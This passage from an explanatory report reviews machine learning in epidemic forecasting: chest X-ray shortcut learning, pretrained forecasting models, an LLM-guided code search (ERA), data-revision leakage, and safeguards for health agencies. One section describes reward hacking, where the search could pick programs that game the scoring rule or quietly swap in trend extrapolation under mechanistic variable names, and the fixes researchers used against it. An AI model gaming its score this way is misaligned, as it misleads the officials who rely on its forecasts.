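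The swapped marker raised the negative patient's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive patient's odds by a factor of nearly 300. At most four of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Only a few images were edited, so the exact factors matter less than the finding that a letter on the film could reverse the model's prediction.

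The fifth step also shows that the networks could learn real signs of disease, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the performance. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and part of the remainder probably came from shortcuts that work in many places. For instance, *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* explains that sicker patients are often X-rayed lying down and healthier ones standing up. A model that predicts severity from the patient's position could pass a test at another hospital that does the same, so external validation catches many shortcuts but not all.

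Cropping the images does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) kept only the lung area, but their best-scoring models still appeared to rely on the patient's age or on traces of image processing. DeGrave and Janizek instead recommended, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital in a study supply images of patients both with and without the disease. They had built and tested hundreds of model variants and found that the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of network.

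### Use in hospitals and later evidence

Some models reached users. In February 2021 the health service in England used QCovid to identify more people to vaccinate early and advise to stay at home. In March 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration gave emergency authorisation to a screening device based on machine learning, which it described as the first of its kind in the country, according to VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis*. Hospitals also used models that no scientific paper had described, and some developers put risk calculators online before publishing how they worked.

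Showing that a model helped patients requires a comparison, ideally a randomised trial, between patients whose doctors saw its estimates and similar patients whose doctors did not. A model's use or authorisation does not show that patients did better. Nor does a good C index, because doctors may already recognise the patients the model flags, or may have no better treatment to give them. Several of the best models were at least accurate enough to justify such a trial.

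Even after the new reporting standards, researchers still rarely tested their models on new populations. Chan (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence for Infectious Disease Surveillance, Diagnosis, and Prognosis*, reviewed 77 studies from January 2020 to April 2024 and found that researchers had not validated most of the models in different groups of patients. The review included only studies with public datasets, so it may miss good work on private hospital records.

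The same public X-ray collections are still in use. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) trained its model on four of them. The study removed children's images and the duplicates that could be found, but warned that some collections do not identify patients, so X-rays of one person may be in both the training and the validation data. Large hospital archives are a better source of data. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) describes a general chest X-ray model trained on 341,355 examinations from 15 American hospitals and clinics. The model performed about as well as expert readers on 20,000 unseen studies. Those archives are private, however, so outsiders have difficulty checking the result.

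## Pretrained models, language models and AI-written forecasting code, 2023–2026

Epidemic forecasting models often have little data to learn from. Ten years of weekly influenza counts from one state come to only about 520 numbers, while a chest X-ray model can learn from hundreds of thousands of images. Since 2023, some researchers have tried to get around this shortage by training models on time series from other fields. Others use language models to process written reports about policies and variants, or to write and improve the forecasting programs.

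### Models trained on series from other fields

A pretrained time-series model works somewhat like a language model. Its developers cut long records of numbers, such as electricity use, road traffic and shop sales, into short stretches and train a neural network to predict each stretch from the ones before it. After enough examples, the network can continue a series it has never seen. A health agency can give it the last few months of hospital admissions and get a forecast without first training it on the disease. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

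*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two pretrained models, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, with 13 other methods on 40 public datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue and tuberculosis. The two pretrained models had the lowest typical errors for short, medium and long forecasts, with no statistically significant difference between them. They did best on airborne diseases. Older machine-learning methods were better for mosquito-borne diseases, whose outbreaks are more irregular, and sometimes for short series full of zeros. The comparison scored only single-number forecasts, not prediction intervals.

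*Chronos-2* (2026) reports a harder test, against the ensemble of RespiCast, Europe's forecast hub. Without training on the European data, the model had a better weighted interval score (WIS) than the ensemble at the longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. Its score improved further when it forecast all the countries together, since their epidemics tend to rise and fall together. A pretrained model also doesn't need the volunteer teams that a hub depends on. But the RespiCast teams had only the incomplete figures available each week, so the comparison is fair only if Chronos-2 received the same figures.

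### A language model that reads about variants and policies

PandemicLLM, published in 2025, is a system that uses text in its forecasts, because text can warn of changes that case counts don't yet show. Before Omicron reached an American state in late 2021, for example, that state's case counts did not show it, but reports from southern Africa described a variant that spread quickly and infected people who were already immune. For each state and week, PandemicLLM assembles a description that includes recent hospital and vaccination figures, facts about the population, current policies and what scientists know about the circulating variants. A language model, which the researchers trained further on past examples, then predicts the trend in hospital admissions as one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

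According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence reimagines infectious disease forecasting* (2025), researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities built the first tool to use a large language model to predict infectious disease risk, with federal support. HospiMedica's *New AI Tool Accurately Predicts Spread of Infectious Disease* reports that the team applied it to 19 months of past COVID-19 data from US states. It consistently outperformed existing tools, including the best models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Its advantage was largest in volatile phases, which is promising because the hub's models had done worst in those phases.

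A category is easier to predict than a number, however, and less useful for planning. Suppose a state had 500 admissions last week and any rise of more than 20% counts as substantial. A forecast of "substantial increase" is then correct whether the state admits 620 or 1,500 patients next week. Hub forecasts are numbers with intervals, so an evaluator has to convert them into categories before comparing them with PandemicLLM's. The conversion discards information about the size of the change, which the hub teams had tried to predict.

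The test was also retrospective, so the language model's training data may have included text about the waves it predicted, a possibility that a live test would rule out.

### How ERA writes a forecasting program

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) uses a language model to write forecasting software. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They tried it on six scientific tasks, including forecasting COVID-19 admissions.

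1. The researchers give the language model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule. For COVID-19, the data were past weekly hospital admissions and the population of each state, and the score was the WIS.
2. The language model writes a complete forecasting program. A computer runs it on past weeks and records its score.
3. A search procedure picks one of the programs written so far and asks the language model to improve it, supplying the code and its score.
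4. The computer runs and scores the new version, and the search repeats the third step. Each COVID-19 run produced 2,000 programs.

Each program is linked to the one it came from, so together they form a tree. If the search always rewrote the best program, it could get stuck making small changes to one idea. ERA therefore gives each program u a priority and rewrites the one with the highest:

$$\text{priority}(u) = r(u) + c\cdot\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

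Here r(u) is the program's rank among all those written so far, scaled so that the best is near 1 and the worst near 0, and n is the number of programs. V(u) is one plus the number of programs descended from u, N is the sum of V over the whole tree, and c is a constant that Aygün and colleagues set to 1. The second term is large for programs that the search has rarely tried to improve.

Suppose the tree has 100 programs and N is 400, so the second term is 0.2 ÷ (1 + V). The best program already has 48 descendants, so V is 49 and its priority is 1 + 0.004 = 1.004. A slightly worse program, with a rank score of 0.98, has no descendants, so V is 1 and its priority is 0.98 + 0.1 = 1.08. The search rewrites the second program because its priority is higher.

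On an influenza task, Aygün and colleagues compared this search with asking a language model for 1,000 separate programs and keeping the best one. The table shows each method's best WIS from three tries.

| Language model | Best of 1,000 separate programs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
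| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 74.6 |

The search improved every model's score, but scores typically vary by about a point between runs, so the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too small to distinguish from that variation. The COVID-19 experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the worst score here. These scores come from the same past weeks that guided the search, so they measure how well the search optimises, not how well the programs forecast new weeks.

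The researchers also had ERA write its own versions of eight models from the COVID-19 hub, using only their short public descriptions, and six of them scored better than the originals. The other two originals used outside data that ERA lacked. The researchers then had the language model compare these versions in pairs and asked ERA to combine the strengths of each pair. Of 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both models they came from. The successful ones often combined a model of the usual seasonal pattern or of recent trends with something more complex.

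The paper's abstract highlights 14 models that outperformed the CDC ensemble and every other individual model, but this result comes from forecasts made on only three dates in April 2025. With dozens of candidates and three weeks of data, some would probably have beaten the ensemble by luck, just as some search queries in Google Flu Trends matched the influenza figures by chance.

### The 11% lead over the CDC ensemble

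The main COVID-19 result covers the whole 2024/25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for the program that did best over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. These forecasts had an average WIS of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the CDC ensemble, an improvement of 11%. The search did not use the outcomes being forecast.

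It did, however, use better data than the hub's teams had. Aygün and colleagues downloaded the admission figures once, on 1 May 2025, and used that version for every forecast date. They acknowledge in their methods section that this ignored differences from the data available on each date. A University of Virginia forecaster who had submitted to the COVID-19 hub during the pandemic warned in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (September 2025) that models that look strong on past data often fail in real time because agencies later correct their figures.

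Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much this mattered, using files that Aygün and colleagues shared with them. For each state and week, they checked how much the latest admission figure available to live forecasters later changed. They sorted the 1,430 state-weeks into five groups by the size of that change and divided ERA's average WIS by the CDC ensemble's in each group.

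| Later change in the latest figure | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| **All** | **100%** | **0.89** |

Where the data barely changed, ERA had no advantage, and where they changed most, its score was 31% better.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 600 COVID-19 patients entered a state's hospitals in the week before Christmas, but holiday delays meant that only 400 were in the database when forecasts were due. The following week, 620 patients are admitted. Two forecasters use the same method, repeating the latest figure with a 95% interval of 150 on either side. One forecasts live, and the other tests the method the following May. The table shows their scores, calculated from only the median and the 95% interval.

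| | Live forecast | Test in May |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure, used as the median | 400 | 600 |
| 95% interval | 250–550 | 450–750 |
| Half the median's error | 110 | 10 |
| 95% interval, weighted | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| **WIS (sum ÷ 1.5)** | **125** | **11.7** |

The method is identical, so the difference comes from the data. Real forecasters face this problem every week. CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 2,000 US hospital admissions for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common winter infection, in the week ending 21 November 2026. The latest count available at the time was 1,200 admissions "so far reported" for the week ending 7 November.

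Bracher and Funk picked out the nine state-weeks, out of 1,430, with the largest revisions, measured in admissions. In these, the CDC ensemble had an average WIS of 189 and ERA had 88. The nine cases accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage, and a single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28%.

Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain. When they sorted the state-weeks by the number of admissions later added or removed, ERA's advantage nearly vanished where the change was ten or fewer, with a relative WIS of 0.98 across 61% of state-weeks. This strongly supports their conclusion. ERA was still 5–8% better where the latest figure changed by only 1–10%, but this can be consistent with leakage because the WIS depends on the number of admissions, and a 4% change in a large state may be 100 patients. Small changes are most common in small states and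 quiet weeks, so the sorting can't show how ERA would have done with live data in a large state at the peak. Bracher and Funk also point out that matching the CDC ensemble is still impressive for a single automated system.

Other new methods have similar results. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) presents Influpaint, which treats a season as a picture with one row per state and one column per week. It fills in the future weeks as photo software repairs a damaged image. Its total WIS was 6% lower than that of the CDC's influenza ensemble in 2023–24 and 19% lower in 2024–25. Influpaint also received the final figures, as the paper states. The ERA case suggests that leakage could account for all of Influpaint's lead over the ensemble.

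### The live test of 2025/26

According to Google Research (2026), its team then began submitting live influenza forecasts for every US state when the CDC's challenge opened in November 2025, and joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs soon afterwards. Like every other team, it had to use each week's incomplete figures.

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the system consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hub ensembles for all three diseases. Nicholas Reich of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, has a conflict of interest because he is a consultant on the project and co-wrote the paper. However, the hubs publish the forecasts, so others can rescore them. Bracher and Funk, who had shown that the earlier gain came from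 leakage, call the system's live performance convincing.

The live result doesn't validate the 2024/25 figure, because the team had changed the method. The earlier system selected one program for each period, whereas the new one combined many programs of different types into an ensemble. The ensemble should be steadier, for the same reason that the hubs' ensembles are steadier than their member models.

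The team also had to stop the search from choosing programs that improved the score without forecasting better, a problem AI researchers call reward hacking. A search that tries thousands of programs will find such programs if they exist. In controlled tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring forecast errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. The next table shows one way a program could exploit an ordinary score when 2,000 patients arrive in a large state and 20 in a small one.

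| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the large state | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Forecast for the small state | 16 | 5 |
| Sum of errors in admissions | 204 | 115 |
| Sum of errors in logarithms | 0.33 | 1.44 |

Program B scores better when errors are measured in numbers of patients, although its forecast for the small state is useless. The logarithmic scale measures each error relative to the number of patients, so Program A scores better. Bosse (2024) recommends this scale for epidemics because infections grow by multiplication, and found that using it changed the ranking of forecasters in the European COVID-19 hub.

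A drawback of the logarithmic scale is that it counts a 5% error in California the same as one in Wyoming, though the California error involves far more hospital beds. Google's published ranking for 2025/26 uses logarithms and the 2024/25 comparison used admissions, so the two results do not establish a trend.

The system's other safeguard is an automated judge that checks whether each program still follows the requested scientific theory. If the researchers ask for a compartmental model, the language model could raise the score by replacing the transmission equations with an extrapolation of the recent trend, while keeping variable names such as "susceptible" and "infected". The program would forecast well for a while but mislead anyone who used it to study transmission. An ensemble full of such programs would also lose its variety. Neither safeguard protects against data revisions, so the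 live test was necessary.

In the 2025/26 season, a largely automated system forecast as well as the combined work of many expert teams, under real reporting delays. This matters most for places and diseases that have no expert teams. RSV is a partial example, because national hospital records for it began only in late 2023 and the system still worked with about two winters of data. But RSV returns every winter and doctors have known it for decades, so a short record is much easier to work with for RSV than for a new disease.

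The system made thousands of forecasts, but one season is a small sample because influenza rises and falls in most states at roughly the same time, which leaves only a few independent tests. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak in admissions was within the range its experts had expected, although the individual diseases did not all behave as predicted. Bracher and Funk add that the relative performance of models can vary markedly over time.

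### Ten years of FluSight

The longest record for judging one good season comes from FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight Influenza Forecasting* analyses ten seasons between 2014/15 and 2024/25, excluding 2020/21. In the six seasons before the pandemic, teams forecast the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and statistical models generally did better than compartmental or machine-learning models. In the four later seasons, teams forecast hospital admissions, and no type of model was consistently better. The CDC's ensemble was among the best forecasts every season.

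In Influpaint's evaluation, the same ensemble ranked only 8th of 33 in 2023–24 and 20th of 43 in 2024–25. The most likely reason is again the scoring scale. The ten-year study used a log scale for the hospital seasons, while Influpaint's ranking added up errors in admissions, which gives most weight to large states and peak weeks. In 2024–25 the ensemble's 90% intervals also contained only 76% of later values, and misses at the peak add a lot to the total error when it is measured in admissions.

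Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Experience probably helps, but teams that forecast badly may also drop out sooner, which would produce the same pattern. A new automated system without that experience did well in 2025/26, perhaps because ERA's method lets it reuse ideas from models that experienced teams had refined.

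*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) offers one explanation for the lack of a consistent winner. In one experiment, a language model proposed structures for an influenza model, and a search fitted and compared them. When fitting stopped too early, the scores were unreliable and the search overfitted to them. When fitting was thorough, the search ended up with the baseline model, because the data contained too little information to show which structure was better. If several types of model fit past winters about equally well, chance will largely decide which one forecasts the next winter best.

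### Why the 2026 benchmarks disagree

Competitions take years to produce results, so researchers also build benchmarks, which are fixed collections of past data for comparing models. Results from the 2026 benchmarks conflict. Panja and colleagues found that repeating the last value was the worst of their 15 methods. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, found that most of their 14 methods did worse than repeating the last value when forecasting one day to one month ahead. Eleven of those methods used a map of neighbouring regions, on the theory that an outbreak next door gives early warning. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *IDOBE*, tested 11 models on separate outbreaks and found that fairly simple neural networks were the most reliable.

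| | Lyu and colleagues | Panja and colleagues | Adiga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 11 datasets, mostly COVID-19 | 40 datasets, 8 diseases | 10,799 outbreaks, 13 diseases |
| Longest forecast | 4 weeks | 30 days, 12 weeks or 24 months, depending on the data | 4 weeks |
| Pretrained models tested | None | TimesFM and Chronos-2 | None |
| Repeating the last value | Better than most models | Worst | Not tested |

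Much of the conflict comes from different forecast horizons. Repeating last week's count is a good forecast for next week, but repeating last month's dengue count for the next two years misses the effect of every rainy season. Training data also matter. Lyu and colleagues retrained each neural network from scratch on the latest 100 observations, or just over three months of daily data. That is a realistic amount for an outbreak but very little for training a neural network. Pretrained models avoid this limit, so they might well have beaten a forecast that repeats the last value in the same test.

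Pretrained models may also have an unfair advantage, because their training data can include public datasets that a benchmark later uses as a test. Many of the datasets in EpiCastBench have been public for years. Aygün and colleagues report that GIFT-Eval, a general time-series benchmark, had to change its definition of "zero-shot" in August 2025 because test data had leaked widely into pretrained models.

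Some of the neural networks' advantage in the results of Adiga and colleagues may come from training on how the same wave ended in nearby states. They divided the outbreaks at random, using 60% to train the networks, 20% to tune them and 20% to test them. The statistical models used only the earlier weeks of the outbreak they were forecasting, but a network could train on Ohio's COVID-19 wave of winter 2020 and then be tested on Indiana's, which had a similar shape in the same weeks. Dividing the outbreaks by date would have prevented this.

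Lyu and colleagues also tested TusoAI, an AI system that, like ERA, rewrites a model's code to raise its score. After running for 24 hours on influenza data from before the pandemic, it produced a model that forecast better than repeating the last value on 6 of the 11 datasets. TusoAI had instructions to use the map of neighbouring regions and tried more than 250 ways of doing so. When the researchers removed every part of the model that used the map, its forecasts often improved. The map may be a poor guide to how a disease spreads because states that share a border do not necessarily exchange many travellers.

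### New pathogens and sudden surges

None of the live tests included a new pathogen, and only one of the recent comparisons examined a new disease's first wave. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) used London's COVID-19 deaths from February to July 2020 to compare a physics-informed neural network with an ordinary compartmental simulation built on the same equations. Training penalizes the network, a hybrid model, whenever its output breaks those equations, so it learns to produce curves that obey them. Both models estimated the basic reproduction number from the deaths reported so far and forecast up to four weeks ahead.

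The researchers also tested both on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true answer. The table gives each model's WIS relative to a baseline that repeats the last value.

| | Simulated, R₀ = 1.5 | Simulated, R₀ = 2.0 | London, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative WIS, neural network | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.63 |
| Relative WIS, simulation | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.88 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, neural network | 55% | 32% | 39% |
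| Coverage of 90% intervals, simulation | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, baseline | 58% | 59% | 79% |

Both models were excellent on the simulated epidemics, which followed the equations the models assumed. On the real epidemic, both were far less accurate than repeating the last value. Around the peak, their forecasts for one week ahead were about twice the actual deaths, and those for three to four weeks ahead were four to seven times too high. The equations had no term for the lockdown or for people's caution, so the models kept projecting growth after transmission had slowed. Rama and colleagues left such terms out to compare the two methods in their simplest form, and versions that include them would probably do better. But the models had an advantage over real forecasters in March 2020, because they used published estimates of how long people are infectious and how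 many die at each age.

The neural network did better than the simulation in London, perhaps because it is more flexible when an epidemic departs from the simulation's equations. Rama and colleagues are tentative about this explanation because they tested only one wave. When they used only the latest five weeks of data and weighted them equally, the network's errors fell by 5–16%, and the coverage of its 90% intervals rose from 39% to 62%.

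Other benchmarks covered surges of known diseases. Lyu and colleagues scored periods of rapid growth separately and found that every method forecast too few cases in them. All but two methods did significantly worse than repeating the last observed value. During a month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri around New Year, several methods predicted only a slight rise, and others detected the outbreak only when it was nearly over. Adiga and colleagues found that exponential smoothing, a simple statistical method, was the best of their models before the peak, and a more complex neural network was the best after it.

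Because IDOBE divides outbreaks at random, it also does not test forecasts of a new disease, although it was designed with novel outbreaks in mind. The networks trained on outbreaks of all 13 diseases and then forecast other outbreaks of the same diseases. Training on 12 diseases and testing on the thirteenth would come closer to the situation in early 2020.

Wei and colleagues tested EpiGuard, their automated warning system, on a past outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection usually caught from contaminated fresh produce. They gave it 12 weeks of case counts and had it forecast the next four. It forecast the rise before the official outbreak notice appeared, and its numbers stayed close to the later counts. The result is encouraging but covers only one outbreak. US cases of cyclosporiasis also rise almost every summer, so a forecast of an increase in late spring would usually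 be right even in a year without an unusual outbreak.

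## Safeguards before a forecast informs a public health decision

A health agency can apply the same checks to a forecast whether an epidemiologist or a language model wrote the code. The agency has to set up some checks before an outbreak and run others every week, and the rest concern the decision itself. Most address a failure that occurred during COVID-19 or earlier.

### Archives of data as first reported

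An archive that keeps every release of the data lets researchers test a model on the figures a forecaster would have had at the time. Delphi's COVIDcast records two dates for each number, the day the events happened and the "issue date" on which Delphi published that version. Suppose Delphi published a state's admissions for the week before Christmas as 400 on 28 December, 560 a week later and 600 in May. A researcher who requests the data "as of" 28 December receives 400. Reinhart and colleagues explain that a team can also use these records to learn how early values usually change, and to leave out values that are too new to trust.

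COVIDcast returns the latest version of its data unless the user asks for an earlier one, so a careless researcher can let later revisions into a retrospective test. Bracher and Funk write that studies built on the hubs' records regularly fail to reconstruct the data available at the time, and that many authors only mention this as a limitation. EpiBenchmark, a new tool still at version 0.0.1 in 2026, addresses the problem by fetching and freezing the data for each date, so that everyone scores against the same figures.

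Definitions can change over time, as counts do. In April 2025, the scheme that classifies coronavirus samples into variants split the group 24D, and some viruses that laboratories had recorded as 24D became 25B. A nowcast made in March could not have included 25B. The US variant hub therefore saves the classification scheme in use on each nowcast date, waits 90 days for late samples, and then classifies all the samples with the saved scheme, as *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* describes.

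An archive cannot recover data releases that nobody saved, and many data providers keep no public record of their revisions. An archive also cannot remove text about a past wave from a language model's training data.

### Forecasts filed before the outcome

Filing forecasts in advance prevents every kind of leakage. It also stops a team from trying many versions of a model after the event and publishing only the best. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept its submissions in a public code repository and in Zoltar, a forecast archive, so anyone can rescore them. Because retrospective tests easily go wrong, Bracher and Funk advise researchers to compare models with the hubs' forecasts prospectively.

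A four-week forecast cannot be scored until four weeks later, and an epidemic that doubles every week grows sixteenfold in that time. Teams that file forecasts in advance can still do well in a competition by luck, so an agency should look for a good record over several seasons.

### A baseline to beat

Comparing a complex model with a simple baseline shows whether the added complexity improves the forecasts. In its first season, 2024–25, the variant hub compared five models with a simple one that pooled virus samples from the whole country. Most of the five did about as well as the simple model or slightly worse.

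The right baseline for a model is whatever the agency would use without it. For next week that may be the latest count, and for next winter an average of past winters. If the agency is buying a new data source, such as search queries, the baseline should already include the official counts. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, by four analysts at the UK Health Security Agency, distinguishes three kinds of early warning. An "association" lead is a match that researchers find in hindsight, and a "predictive" lead improves forecasts of data the model has not seen. An "operational" lead, the only kind an agency can act on, still improves those forecasts after reporting delays.

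For a new disease, the latest count may be the only sensible baseline. A model that beats its baseline may still have prediction intervals too narrow to plan with.

### Coverage in each phase of the epidemic

A forecast's average performance over a season can hide failures during surges, so an agency should group past weeks by phase of the epidemic and count how often the outcome fell above the prediction interval and how often it fell below. It needs both counts because preparing a hospital for too few patients does much more harm than preparing it for too many.

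CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes and that its accuracy had declined during such changes that season. The warning is useful, but a planner also needs to know how much accuracy declined.

### A bed-planning example

Suppose a hospital can open extra beds at a cost of 1 unit, and that a shortage of beds would cost 10. If p is the probability of a shortage without the extra beds, the expected cost of waiting is 10p. Opening the beds is cheaper when

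$$10p > 1, \qquad \text{so when } p > 0.10$$

The hospital's current capacity equals the upper end of the forecast's 95% interval. If the interval is well calibrated, demand has a 2.5% chance of exceeding capacity. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.25, and under this forecast waiting is the better choice.

If only 50% of outcomes during surges fall inside these intervals, and 90% of the misses are above the upper limit, the real risk of a shortage is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, and waiting has an expected cost of 4.5.

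| True coverage of the 95% interval | Share of misses above it | Risk of a shortage | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Half | 2.5% | 0.25 | Wait |
| 90% | Half | 5% | 0.5 | Wait |
| 80% | Half | 10% | 1.0 | Equal |
| 70% | Nine in ten | 27% | 2.7 | Open beds |
| 50% | Nine in ten | 45% | 4.5 | Open beds |

If nine in ten of the outcomes that fall outside the prediction interval are above it, the advice reverses once coverage drops below about 89%. The hubs recorded much larger shortfalls in coverage during surges.

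The hospital can replace the stated 2.5% with an estimate from its own record. If admissions exceeded the upper limit in 9 of 20 past surge weeks, the estimated risk is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 68%. Even the lower end is well above 10%. The true uncertainty is larger because forecasts for neighbouring weeks tend to miss together, so the 20 weeks provide fewer than 20 independent tests.

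A harder problem is that nobody knows for certain whether a surge has begun. Let q be the probability that one has, and suppose the 2.5% risk is accurate in quiet weeks. The overall risk is then 0.45q + 0.025(1 − q), which passes 10% when q reaches about 18%. The hospital should therefore open the beds at that point, even though a surge is still fairly unlikely.

The decision depends on the costs. If a shortage cost only twice as much as the beds, the hospital would wait even at a 45% risk, and if it cost 50 times as much, the hospital would act even at 2.5%. Checking coverage changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the stated risk and the real one. The official has to choose the ratio, because it is a judgement about harm and the forecaster has no special knowledge of that. The example also treats every shortage as equally bad. If instead each extra bed costs 1 and each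 patient without a bed costs 10, the hospital should provide enough beds that admissions have a 10% chance of exceeding them.

### Ensembles

An agency that relies on a single model is exposed to that model's mistakes, as users of IHME's bell curve were. Combining models reduces the errors they do not share. If seven models each have a typical error of 20 admissions and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 15, and adding hundreds of similar models would lower it only to about 14.

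Forecasting models share errors because they use the same incomplete counts and mostly assume that behaviour won't change. An ensemble therefore gives little protection against a surge that none of its models predicts. The number of models matters less than how different they are. The CDC's influenza ensemble of late May 2026 combined seven models, which could be plenty if they work in different ways.

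### External validation and recalibration

A model can fail when it moves to another hospital, country or season, as the chest X-ray models did. Before relying on a model, an agency should test it on the agency's own recent records. The simplest version of this test uses data from a later period than the one used to fit the model. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, a review of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that only 3 of 19 population-level forecasting studies explicitly reported such a test.

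If the ranking or central forecast is sound but the probabilities are wrong, recalibration may be enough. For example, if a model's median is 100 admissions and its upper limit is 130, but past intervals needed to be twice as wide to have the right coverage, the agency raises the upper limit to 160. A correction estimated in a quiet autumn will be too small for a winter surge, and one estimated during a surge will make the intervals too wide by spring.

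Local knowledge may also help. In the variant hub, models submitted for a single place did better than those submitted for every state, possibly because the local teams had more data and got it sooner.

### People missing from the data

A forecast can score well overall and still be useless for people whom its data do not cover. In the COVIDcast database, search data had large gaps, and so did other series. When Reinhart and colleagues described the database in 2021, its symptom survey and hospital-admission claims covered between 20% and 60% of US counties. A simple first step is to map the places with no data. The forecast should then be scored separately for each kind of area and each age or income group, where the records allow it.

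Few researchers check for bias across demographic and socioeconomic groups. Birdi and colleagues found 18 machine-learning studies that considered bias, of which five looked at age, sex or ethnicity and four at socioeconomic status.

Scoring forecasts by group cannot reveal infections that are missing from the official counts. Suppose a district has 100 infections among people with health insurance and 100 among people without it, but only the insured get tested. The official count is 100, so a model that forecasts 100 scores perfectly while missing half of the infections. To estimate the missing infections, an agency needs a source that does not depend on routine testing, such as a random-sample survey, wastewater or deaths above the normal level.

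### Published code

Outsiders could find the faults in Imperial College's simulation and in ERA's test because the researchers had released their code or data. Most researchers don't share their code. *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, a review of models that predict who will need hospital care, found that 17 of its studies (15%) had made their code available. Companies may have commercial reasons to withhold code, and patient records usually have to stay private, but an agency can still require access for its own reviewers.

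Published code helps only if somebody has the time and skill to run it, and a program can run without errors on wrong inputs. If an AI wrote the forecasting program, the agency should also ask for a record of the search that produced it, including how many programs the search tried, because luck probably explains more of the top score among 2,000 programs than among five.

### A rule for withdrawing a forecast

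The CDC withdrew its case forecasts in the middle of a wave. An agency that decides in advance under what condition it will withdraw a forecast does not have to argue during a wave about whether to do so.

For example, an agency could withdraw a one-week-ahead forecast for a state if at least three of the last eight outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. If the intervals are accurate and the weeks independent, this happens by chance in about 0.6% of eight-week periods. If true coverage has fallen to 50%, it happens in about 86% of them. In practice, misses cluster, so a sound forecast would be withdrawn somewhat more often than the 0.6% figure implies.

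The rule cannot take effect before the third bad week, when a fast wave may be near its peak. Pooling forecast errors across states gives a quicker signal, though a new variant often makes forecasts for many states miss at once. The agency also has to decide what to publish instead, because otherwise planners will make their own guesses, which nobody scores. A nowcast and a baseline forecast with wide intervals would be a substitute that does not overstate certainty.

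### A named person who decides

A number can turn into a decision without anyone having made it, as with Germany's hospitalisation thresholds in 2021.

Before a forecast informs a decision, a named official should have to state in writing what the forecast assumes, whether those assumptions match the policy under discussion, what evidence points the other way, and at what level of risk the agency would act. This record lets reviewers distinguish a bad forecast from a good one that was used badly. The Joint Research Centre regards human oversight as essential before AI tools for outbreak information are used in real surveillance.

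Oversight adds little if the official approves forecasts without being able to judge them. Officials who override forecasts on instinct can also do worse than the model, so the agency should track the accuracy of overrides as well as forecasts.

### How officials have used forecasts

There is far more evidence on the accuracy of forecasts than on their use. Cramer and colleagues describe short-term forecasts as informing decisions on staffing, school closures and medical supplies, but their study measured the forecasts' accuracy and did not examine any such decision. The clearest examples of use come from accounts of single events, such as the White House's use of IHME's projections and the CDC's use of scenario projections for its booster advice. None of these accounts shows what officials would have done without the projections.

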